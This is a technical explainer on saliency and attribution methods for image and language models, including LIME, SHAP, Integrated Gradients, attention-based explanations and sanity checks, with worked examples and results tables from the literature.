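A mask value m of 1 keeps a pixel and 0 deletes it, and λ is the penalty for deleting a pixel. The goal of a "preservation game" is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high. In the OR example, the deletion game removes both dogs if λ is below 0.5, while the preservation game keeps either one of them.

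The search uses gradient descent, so this method needs the model's gradients as well as its outputs. It also needs a suitable starting point, because the search would never move from the complete two-dog photograph, where the gradient of the score is zero. Fong and Vedaldi start from a circular mask in the centre of the image, just large enough to suppress the score by 99%.

### A local linear fit

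Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of one input. Their method, LIME, works on images as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Grey out random sets of superpixels and run the model on each altered image.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are present, and give altered images closer to the original more weight.

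The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. An image's weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width the user chooses.

That width affects the coefficients LIME assigns. Suppose each removed dog multiplies an image's weight by a. Fitting the four possible inputs of the OR function then gives each dog a coefficient of a/(1 + a). This is one half if all four inputs have the same weight, one third if a is 0.5, and about 0.09 if a is 0.1. As the width narrows, a shrinks and the coefficient approaches 0, which is the occlusion answer.

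A linear model can't match the OR function exactly. With equal weights, it predicts 1.25 for the complete photograph, whose score is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the model is highly nonlinear, and they suggest showing users how closely the linear fit matches the model. They also note that superpixels can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

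### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the players are the n parts of the input, and the value function v(S) gives the score when only the parts in the set S are present. The share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The same number comes from adding the parts one at a time in random order and averaging how much the score rises when part i arrives. In the OR example, the first dog arrives first in half of the orders and raises the score by 1. In the other half it arrives second and adds nothing. Its Shapley value is one half, and so is the other dog's. Integrated Gradients also gives one half each, because the gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0 on the way from the baseline to the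 input.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model predictions. They showed that, once v is fixed, only Shapley values combine three properties:

- The scores satisfy completeness.
- Absent parts get zero.
- If a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

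LIME's usual weights can violate the first and last of these.

Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make a linear fit return Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a mask that keeps k of n parts the weight

(n − 1) / (C(n, k) × k × (n − k))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from n. With four parts, masks that keep one or three parts get a weight of 0.25, and masks that keep two get 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete input, so the fit must match the model exactly at both. In the OR example, this forces the two coefficients to add up to 1, and the best fit to the remaining two inputs is one half each.

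When the input has many parts, KernelSHAP runs the model on only a sample of the possible masks. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared KernelSHAP's regression with averaging over sampled orderings of the parts. Regression gave much more accurate estimates for two decision trees, one that used 10 features and one that used 3 out of 100.

### Which question each answer fits

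| Method | Answer for the two dogs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | How does the score respond to a tiny change in this input? |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | Does the score need this part when everything else is present? |
| RISE | 1 and 1 | How high is the average score when this part is visible? |
| Deletion mask | Both dogs | What is the least that must go for the score to collapse? |
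| Preservation mask | Either dog | What is the least that must stay for the score to survive? |
| LIME | Between 0 and ½ | How much does this part add near this input, if effects simply add up? |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | What is this part's share of the score, averaged over all orders of arrival? |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ and ½ | What is this part's share if all inputs rise from the baseline together? |

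Scores of one half each don't show whether the model needs both dogs or only one. If the model instead computed x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both dogs are visible, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients would again give one half each. Occlusion would give 1 and 1, so it distinguishes the two models. Occlusion is therefore the method to use for finding out whether cropping out one dog would change the label.

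### What replaces the removed part

Most image models can't accept missing pixels, so removed pixels have to be replaced with something. Grey or black is the simplest choice, but a flat patch also carries information. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a model may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a "balloon". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a model can base its prediction on the pattern of the mask instead of the remaining pixels.

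Large grey holes are unfamiliar to a model trained on complete photographs. If covering a dog with grey lowers the model's score, the cause may be the missing dog or the hole itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes and made LIME's explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

Optimised masks are especially prone to this problem, because the search favours any pattern that lowers the score. Fong and Vedaldi got one mask that drew swirls along the rim of a cup and another that left a pole in place but added sharp artefacts to the sky. They made such artefacts less likely by penalising jagged masks, building each mask from a coarse grid and shifting it slightly during the search.

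Blurring avoids sharp edges, and Fong and Vedaldi used it for most of their results. However, Covert and colleagues note that it leaves large, smooth shapes such as mountains recognisable. Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content, produces more natural images, but if half a dog is still visible, the model is likely to fill in the other half. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* recommends both methods but says the field has no agreed best method.

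Changing the model can work better than changing what replaces the removed parts. A vision transformer can run on only some of an image's patches, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that dropping patches substantially reduced the bias caused by filling them in. Another option is to train the model on inputs with parts set to zero, so that it learns to treat zeros as missing data rather than black pixels.

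### Marginal and conditional value functions

The filling can also come from the data. A marginal value function fills the gap with values from randomly chosen examples, regardless of what is still visible. A conditional value function uses only examples that agree with the visible part:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal and conditional Shapley values agree when the features are independent. They can differ when the features are dependent, as with a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, on data where x₂ is always a copy of x₁. If half the examples are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), the average output is 0.5. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, so both kinds of Shapley values sum to the difference, 0.5. The marginal values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the conditional values are 0.25 each, because knowing x₂ is enough to predict the output.

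Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to giving credit to a feature that the model ignores. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and the model used three. The conditional method also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. In a fairness audit, such scores could suggest that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't. They add that having to choose a value function undermines the appeal of a unique solution, since each choice produces different Shapley values.

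Critics object that marginal values are computed from impossible inputs. In the copied-feature example, the marginal method runs the model on (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. *shapr* (2025) argues that the model's output on such inputs has little practical relevance, and that marginal Shapley values are misleading when features are strongly dependent. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), marginal and baseline methods give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the data's statistics. Covert and colleagues also favour the conditional version, because they consider it the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

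Marginal values are better for explaining what a model computes, because they give zero to a feature that the model never uses. However, they depend partly on how the model behaves on inputs where nobody has checked it. Conditional values are better for finding which parts of the input carry information about the output.

Users don't always know whether their Shapley values are conditional or marginal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP assumes independent features and so computes marginal values. Conditional values are harder to compute because the conditional distribution is usually unknown. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) approximates that distribution with large models pre-trained on tables.

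### The cost in model calls

| Method | Model calls for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, with a 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image | 441 |
| RISE | 4,000 for VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet50 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 300 steps, each with a backward pass |
| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values for 196 patches | 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹ |

In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image network. RISE's extra calls to the model bring some benefit, as measured by the deletion score. This is the average class probability as pixels are removed, most important first, so lower is better. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for covering parts of the image with a sliding square.

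*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) treats the 196 patches of a typical vision transformer as the players. Exact Shapley values become practical to compute under strong assumptions. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) splits an image into quadrants, computes their Shapley values with 16 model calls, and then splits only the quadrants with a positive value. If a single pixel is relevant in an image of about a million pixels, this takes at most 160 calls. The guarantee covers tasks in which one positive part makes the whole image positive, such as finding an infected cell among healthy ones.

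### Learning to produce the map in one pass

A newer approach does most of the computation in advance by training a second network, the explainer, to output the map directly. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021) trained an explainer with a loss function derived from the kind of regression KernelSHAP uses. The explainer estimates Shapley values in a single forward pass, orders of magnitude faster than methods that start over for each input.

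Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained their explainer, AHA, to optimise two test scores directly: the deletion score and the insertion score, which rises as important pixels are restored. Using 50,000 images and a vision transformer, they compared AHA with other methods, including TIS, which removes sets of patches, and MDA, which optimises each map separately.

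| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps on the image | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

With its single pass, AHA is about 70 times faster than TIS. It scores slightly better on deletion but worse on insertion. It scores well partly because it was trained on the same measures that the table reports. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are only proxies for the quality of an explanation, and that each new model needs a newly trained explainer.

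One-pass explainers don't always do so well. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) tested one trained on reference explanations. It beat random maps, a weak baseline, in 38 of 40 comparisons. In a separate test of agreement with the reference explanations, it trailed the paper's own method in 37 of 40.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the approach to models that reason in text about an image. It trains a small module to predict the importance of image regions from the model's attention weights. When the model described things that were not in the image, the importance maps tended to be diffuse, and the paper suggests using diffuse maps as a warning sign of such descriptions.

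## How is saliency computed for text and for models that generate text?

Gradient methods for text work on the tokens' embeddings, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. A small step away from the embedding of "good" usually lands on a point that matches no token, so the gradient describes how the model responds to inputs that can't be written as text.

Two common ways to reduce a token's gradient to a single score are to take its norm, which measures its length, and to take its dot product with the token's embedding, which is the text version of gradient times input. The two methods can give completely different results.

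### One sentence by hand

Suppose a sentiment classifier uses embeddings of two numbers, the first for positivity and the second for negation. "Not" is (0, 1), "a" is (0, 0), "good" is (2, 0) and "film" is (0.5, 0). The classifier adds up the embeddings to get a total positivity p and a total negation n, and computes

score = p × (1 − 2n)

For "not a good film", p is 2.5 and n is 1, so the score is −2.5. Every token has the same gradient, (1 − 2n, −2p) = (−1, −5), because the classifier uses only the sum of the embeddings.

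| Method | not | a | good | film | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 20.4 |
| Gradient · embedding | −5.0 | 0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −7.5 |
| Score minus score after deleting the token | −5.0 | 0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −7.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero vectors | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

The norm gives "a" as much importance as "not" because it measures how strongly the score would respond to a change at that position, whatever token is there. In this small model, the dot product equals the effect of deleting each token, but in a deep network it only approximates that effect.

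Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to "not" and none to "good". The method scales the sentence's word vectors up from zero. Increasing "good" raises the score at first but lowers it once the total negation passes one half, and the two effects cancel.

Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline, but there is no token that means "nothing here". Researchers often use zero vectors or the padding token, which extends short texts to a common length. If the padding token's embedding were (0.5, 0), "not" would get −4.5 instead of −2.5. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that ordinary language models never learned to treat either as missing information.

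### Deleting and replacing words

Removal methods have a similar problem. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" leaves an ordinary phrase, but deleting "good" leaves the odd phrase "not a film". In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) ranked words by the dot product and repeatedly removed the least important one for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. The words left should have been the important ones.

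The reduced inputs were mostly nonsense. A reading-comprehension model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained, the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. On each of three tasks, the reduced inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People who saw the reduced reading-comprehension questions scored 31.7 out of 100, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the originals.

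Feng and colleagues attribute this to models being overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. In a question about where the Broncos practised, "Broncos" was the least important word, and the model gave the same answer without it, so a saliency map that didn't highlight "Broncos" would have described the model correctly. But the importance scores were also unstable. In another question, deleting one unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Training the reading-comprehension model to be uncertain about reduced questions increased their average length from 2.3 to 5.0 words without lowering accuracy.

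Another option is to replace words instead of deleting them. ReAgent, a method described in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), swaps each token for plausible alternatives and measures the change in the output. The text stays fluent, but swapping "good" for "bad" adds new evidence as well as removing the old.

Whether a test deletes words or replaces them can change whether an attribution is judged faithful. *ICE* (2026) compared the two methods. On Hindi text, replacing words with retrieved text instead of deleting them raised the faithfulness score for GPT-2 from 65.4% to 68.8%. For Llama 3.1, the score dropped to 35.1%, which the paper classes as "anti-faithful". Results also varied by language, and how finely the tokenizer splits each language does not fully explain the variation. GPT-2 splits Hindi into far more fragments than French, yet its gradient attributions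 scored 66% on Hindi and 15.8% on French.

### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions. Their main models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word and update a hidden state after each word. An attention layer then averaged the hidden states before the final prediction.

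They reasoned that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging, it was about 0.65 on both.

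Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely moved the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 in both cases. They found very different weights for many texts. An exception was hospital summaries that the model labelled as diabetic, where a few words probably decided the prediction.

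A likely reason is that the recurrent network mixes words before they reach the attention layer. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes an LSTM whose states kept traces of a word for up to 30 steps. In "not a good film", the hidden state at "film" can therefore reflect "not" and "good". If every position would give a score of −2.5 on its own, any attention weights will also give −2.5.

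Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and had bypassed the part of the network that computes attention, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not refute the first. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so there will be many weightings that give the same result.

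The first test was whether the models needed learned attention weights at all. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. On one set of news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset can't be used to decide whether attention explains a model's predictions.

Next, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. Arbitrary weights shouldn't help this network.

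| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The adversary is a complete model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to make the same predictions as the LSTM but with different attention weights. These weights were much less useful than the LSTM's, except on the anaemia task.

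Both sets of results can be true because learned attention weights carry information about which words matter but are a poor guide to how much a particular prediction depended on each one. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion by altering the attention weights of trained classifiers. They called attention a noisy predictor of importance and found many cases where gradients better predicted the effect of changing a weight. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several later attempts to repair attention-based explanations, including one that accounts for the size of the vector each weight multiplies, since a large weight on a tiny vector adds little.

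### From attention weights to relevance

Today's language models are transformers with many attention layers, each containing several attention heads in parallel. As with vision transformers, attention rollout gives the same map for every possible output.

Transformer relevance propagation, by Chefer and colleagues, makes the map specific to one output. It multiplies each attention weight's LRP relevance by the gradient of the output score with respect to that weight. It keeps the positive products, averages them over the heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does. If a head places 0.9 of its attention on a full stop but changing that weight would not affect the score, the weight contributes zero because its gradient is zero, whereas rollout would still count the 0.9.

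AttnLRP passes relevance through the attention computation. Ordinary LRP rules cover sums with fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies an attention weight by a content vector, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between the two. If an attention weight of 0.8 times a content value of 3 contributes 2.4 to the score, each gets 1.2. The attention weight's share then flows back to the tokens that determined where the head attended, so a token can get credit for directing attention as well as for supplying content.

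### One map per generated token

A language model generates text one token at a time, so a saliency map for generated text explains the logit or log-probability of a single token, given the prompt and everything the model has written so far. An answer of 100 tokens therefore has 100 maps, each covering one more token than the last. Much of the importance can fall on the model's own earlier words. For example, if the model has written "a good" and the next word is "film", the map for "film" may highlight "a good" more than the user's question.

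The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so their gradients also add up to one map for the answer. Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), makes a map for each next-token logit by combining attention with gradient-based channel weights, as in Grad-CAM. It then aggregates the maps over the answer.

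Removal methods usually keep the original answer fixed, change the prompt, and measure how probable the answer remains. A single run on the changed prompt gives the probability of every token in the answer, so these methods can use the same runs to make every token's saliency map.

### Tracing an answer to its context

For a long answer based on several documents, readers usually want to know which passage a statement came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish passages that support a statement from passages that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no passage supports the statement, but the misread sentence caused it. ContextCite looks for causes:

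1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Delete random sets of sentences and compute the probability of the original statement each time.
3. Convert each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

The coefficients are the attribution scores. ContextCite is close to LIME, but it gives all the altered contexts equal weight. The conversion in step 3 helps because probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0. Suppose the converted value is 4 with the full context, 1 without sentence A, 2 without sentence B and −1 without either. Removing A lowers the value by 3 and removing B lowers it by 2, which adds up to the drop of 5 from removing both. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.27. The separate drops of 0.25 and 0.10 add up to 0.35, but removing both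 sentences lowers the probability by 0.71.

A statement usually depends on only a few sentences in the context, so ContextCite can use fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradient norms and text similarity on three datasets and two models. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The tests measured how much the answer's probability dropped when sentences were deleted, which favours ContextCite because it learns from deletions.

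Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ContextCite to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time.

If two sentences state the same fact, ContextCite can split the credit between them, as LIME does with the two dogs, without showing that either one alone would have been enough. The model may also be able to state the fact without the context. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the identified source sentences had a limited effect for every method it tested, because models can write plausible text from memory.

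### Image patches in vision-language models

A vision-language model turns an image into visual tokens, one for each patch, and processes them alongside the text. Every generated word can therefore have its own saliency map over the image. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes these maps from numbers the model already produces while generating text.

Their method relies on the fact that a transformer adds the outputs of its attention heads to a running vector, which a final matrix turns into logits. Ignoring a normalisation step, the direct contribution of patch p to a word's logit is

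c(p) = Σ α(p) × h(p) W_V W_O W_U

where the sum runs over all layers and heads. Here α(p) is the attention weight on the patch, h(p) is the patch's vector, and the three matrices carry that vector to the word's logit. The map keeps only positive contributions.

This leaves out indirect routes, such as when a patch changes a question word's vector, which then changes the answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may be more faithful, but theirs needs no extra passes through the model. For models that reason in text before answering, they also multiply the attention from patches to reasoning tokens by the attention from reasoning tokens to the answer. If the attention from a patch to a reasoning token is 0.3 and the attention from that token to the answer is 0.5, the patch gets 0.15 by that route.

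They ran deletion and insertion tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,000 images from each of several datasets. A score of 100 means that the model's answer is as likely as with the full image, and 0 means as likely as with a blank one. These are the results for a set of captioned photographs:

| Method | Deletion, 5% of pixels | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 78.3 | 28.0 |
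| Raw attention | 84.4 | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Saliency-R1's map | 71.0 | 50.3 | 45.2 |

Saliency-R1's map had the best (lowest) deletion score, while AttnLRP had a slightly better (higher) insertion score. AttnLRP's lead on insertion was larger on a second dataset, at 39.7 against 35.9.

Gong and colleagues then trained models with a reward for producing maps that fall inside boxes people had drawn around the relevant part of each image. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of the map inside the box rose from 19% to 30%. Adding the reward raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points over similar training without it. Agreement with the boxes measures plausibility, although Gong and colleagues describe it as faithfulness.

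### Tests of faithfulness on text

One check on a saliency map is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones and see whether the map changes, as it should. Integrated Gradients can fail this check on images because it multiplies the average gradient by the pixels' difference from the baseline, so the outlines of the image stay visible in the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that it did much better on text. After they randomised the layers of BERT, a transformer they had trained to classify sentiment, the new scores had almost no similarity to the old ones.

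They attribute the difference to the last step of the text method, which sums the products over all the embedding's entries. Embeddings have no visible outlines to preserve, and positive and negative products tend to cancel. Passing this check shows that the scores depend on the trained weights, but the scores could still be wrong about which words matter.

Deletion tests also have problems when applied to large language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measures the drop in the next token's probability, but zeros may be as different from a language model's training inputs as grey holes are from an image model's. Another kind of test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that this favours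 methods with high average scores. A method that gives every token a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of the text and can look faithful even though it doesn't rank the tokens.

Researchers can test a saliency method by planting evidence, so that they know the right answer in advance. For example, they can add a made-up word to the positive reviews in the training data and check whether the map for a new review containing that word ranks the word first. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, instead planted evidence in test sentences to check scores for features inside GPT-2 Small. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few active features. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a sentence's sentiment from these features, and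 used SHAP to score each feature's importance to a probe.

They then steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time, and measured the change in the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. Across 116 features, the size of a feature's SHAP score correlated weakly with the size of its effect, at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network probe. The sign of the score didn't reliably predict the direction of the effect. On the neural network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

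To plant evidence, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing sentiment to neutral sentences, or deleted the only sentiment word from others. They then scored how well SHAP identified the features whose activation had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions.

The weak correlations may be due more to the probes than to SHAP. The SHAP scores explain a probe, while the steering effects come from GPT-2. For the linear probe, SHAP's values are exact, so errors in estimating them can't explain the mismatch. The probe and GPT-2 may use the features differently, in which case even a perfect explanation of the probe would not explain GPT-2.

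### Training for faithful attributions

Madsen and colleagues argue that developers should train a model so that its output is still meaningful when words are missing from the input. They call an attribution faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of changing the input, and the model was trained on that kind of change.

Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition for masked words. The developers replaced anywhere from none to all of the tokens, chosen at random, with a special mask token and trained the model to predict the originals. The mask token thus came to represent missing information, and the developers use its embedding as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

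This solves only part of the problem. The model trained on whole tokens and whole masks, but the points on the path between them are blends of the two embeddings. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the path as states the model trained on. A familiar baseline also doesn't ensure that the scores predict the effect of masking a word. In "not a good film", Integrated Gradients gave "good" a score of 0, although deleting it changed the output by 2. The paper's four interpretability metrics don't test the token scores, because they all concern a separate part of the model that links predictions to named concepts.

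The loss in capability appears modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) instead trains models to state which pieces of supplied information influenced their answers. Leaving out a piece that influenced the answer is an omission, and naming one that didn't is a false attribution. The main score is one minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always named every piece or never named any would score 0.5.

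## How can a saliency map be tested against the model it explains?

There is no correct answer to compare a saliency map against, so researchers use other tests. They replace the network's weights with random ones and check whether the map changes, remove the pixels the map ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops, or build tasks in which only one part of the image can determine the label and check whether the map highlights that part. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

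### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The output looked very similar to the maps that some saliency methods produced for Inception v3, so looking at a map is a poor way to find out whether it depends on the model.

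In the cascading version of their weight randomisation test, they randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output down towards the pixels. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- Spearman's rank correlation between the pixel scores, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.
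- The same correlation between the absolute values of the scores.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each map.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized.

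Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The shape of a bird remained visible after several steps, and the correlation between absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The four-pixel linear classifier shows how this can happen:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
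| Pixel value | 56 | 231 | 24 | 2 |
| Trained weight | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained weight × pixel | 84.0 | 300.3 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| Random weight | −0.9 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Random weight × pixel | −50.4 | 254.1 | −9.6 | 3.2 |

The products are in the same order by absolute value for both sets of weights, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs included, the correlation is 0.2. The two sets of weights are in opposite orders by absolute value, but the pixel values differ so much in size that they determine the order of the products' absolute values with either set.

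The label randomisation test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new network on them. The network can only memorise the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained each such network to more than 95% accuracy on its training data, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They argue that if a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the training diagnoses were random, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses. The maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed when the labels were shuffled. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and the digit's shape remained visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

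Convolution can produce edges in a saliency map even without training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one three-by-three kernel, a ReLU at each position and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area they are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient, even if the kernel is random.

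### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it. A trained network's map should also highlight the digit, because the digit determines the label. The two maps can then look alike even if the method works.

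They therefore trained a network to detect whether someone had deleted the bottom half of a digit. On intact digits, Guided Backpropagation's map for this network clearly differed from its map for a network with random weights, so the method's output does depend on the weights, at least for some tasks. But on ordinary photographs it gave nearly the same map for trained and random weights, and someone debugging a photograph classifier doesn't know in advance whether the classifier relies on the main object.

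In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and LRP did poorly on the test that randomises a network's weights. They did much better than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the test that replaces the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measures how far the prediction falls. The comparison covered three networks and 1,000 photographs.

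One cause is that the randomisation test gives noisy maps good scores. SSIM includes the covariance between two maps, which is zero on average if both consist of independent random numbers. A method that ignored the model and drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which improves their score in this test.

Another cause is that a network with random top layers still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank for both networks. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. Binder and colleagues' formula implies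 that, with random weights, the weaker group's contribution has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding a positive contribution from the stronger group.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then change little, but in this test a small change counts as evidence against the map. Binder and colleagues recommend using weight randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

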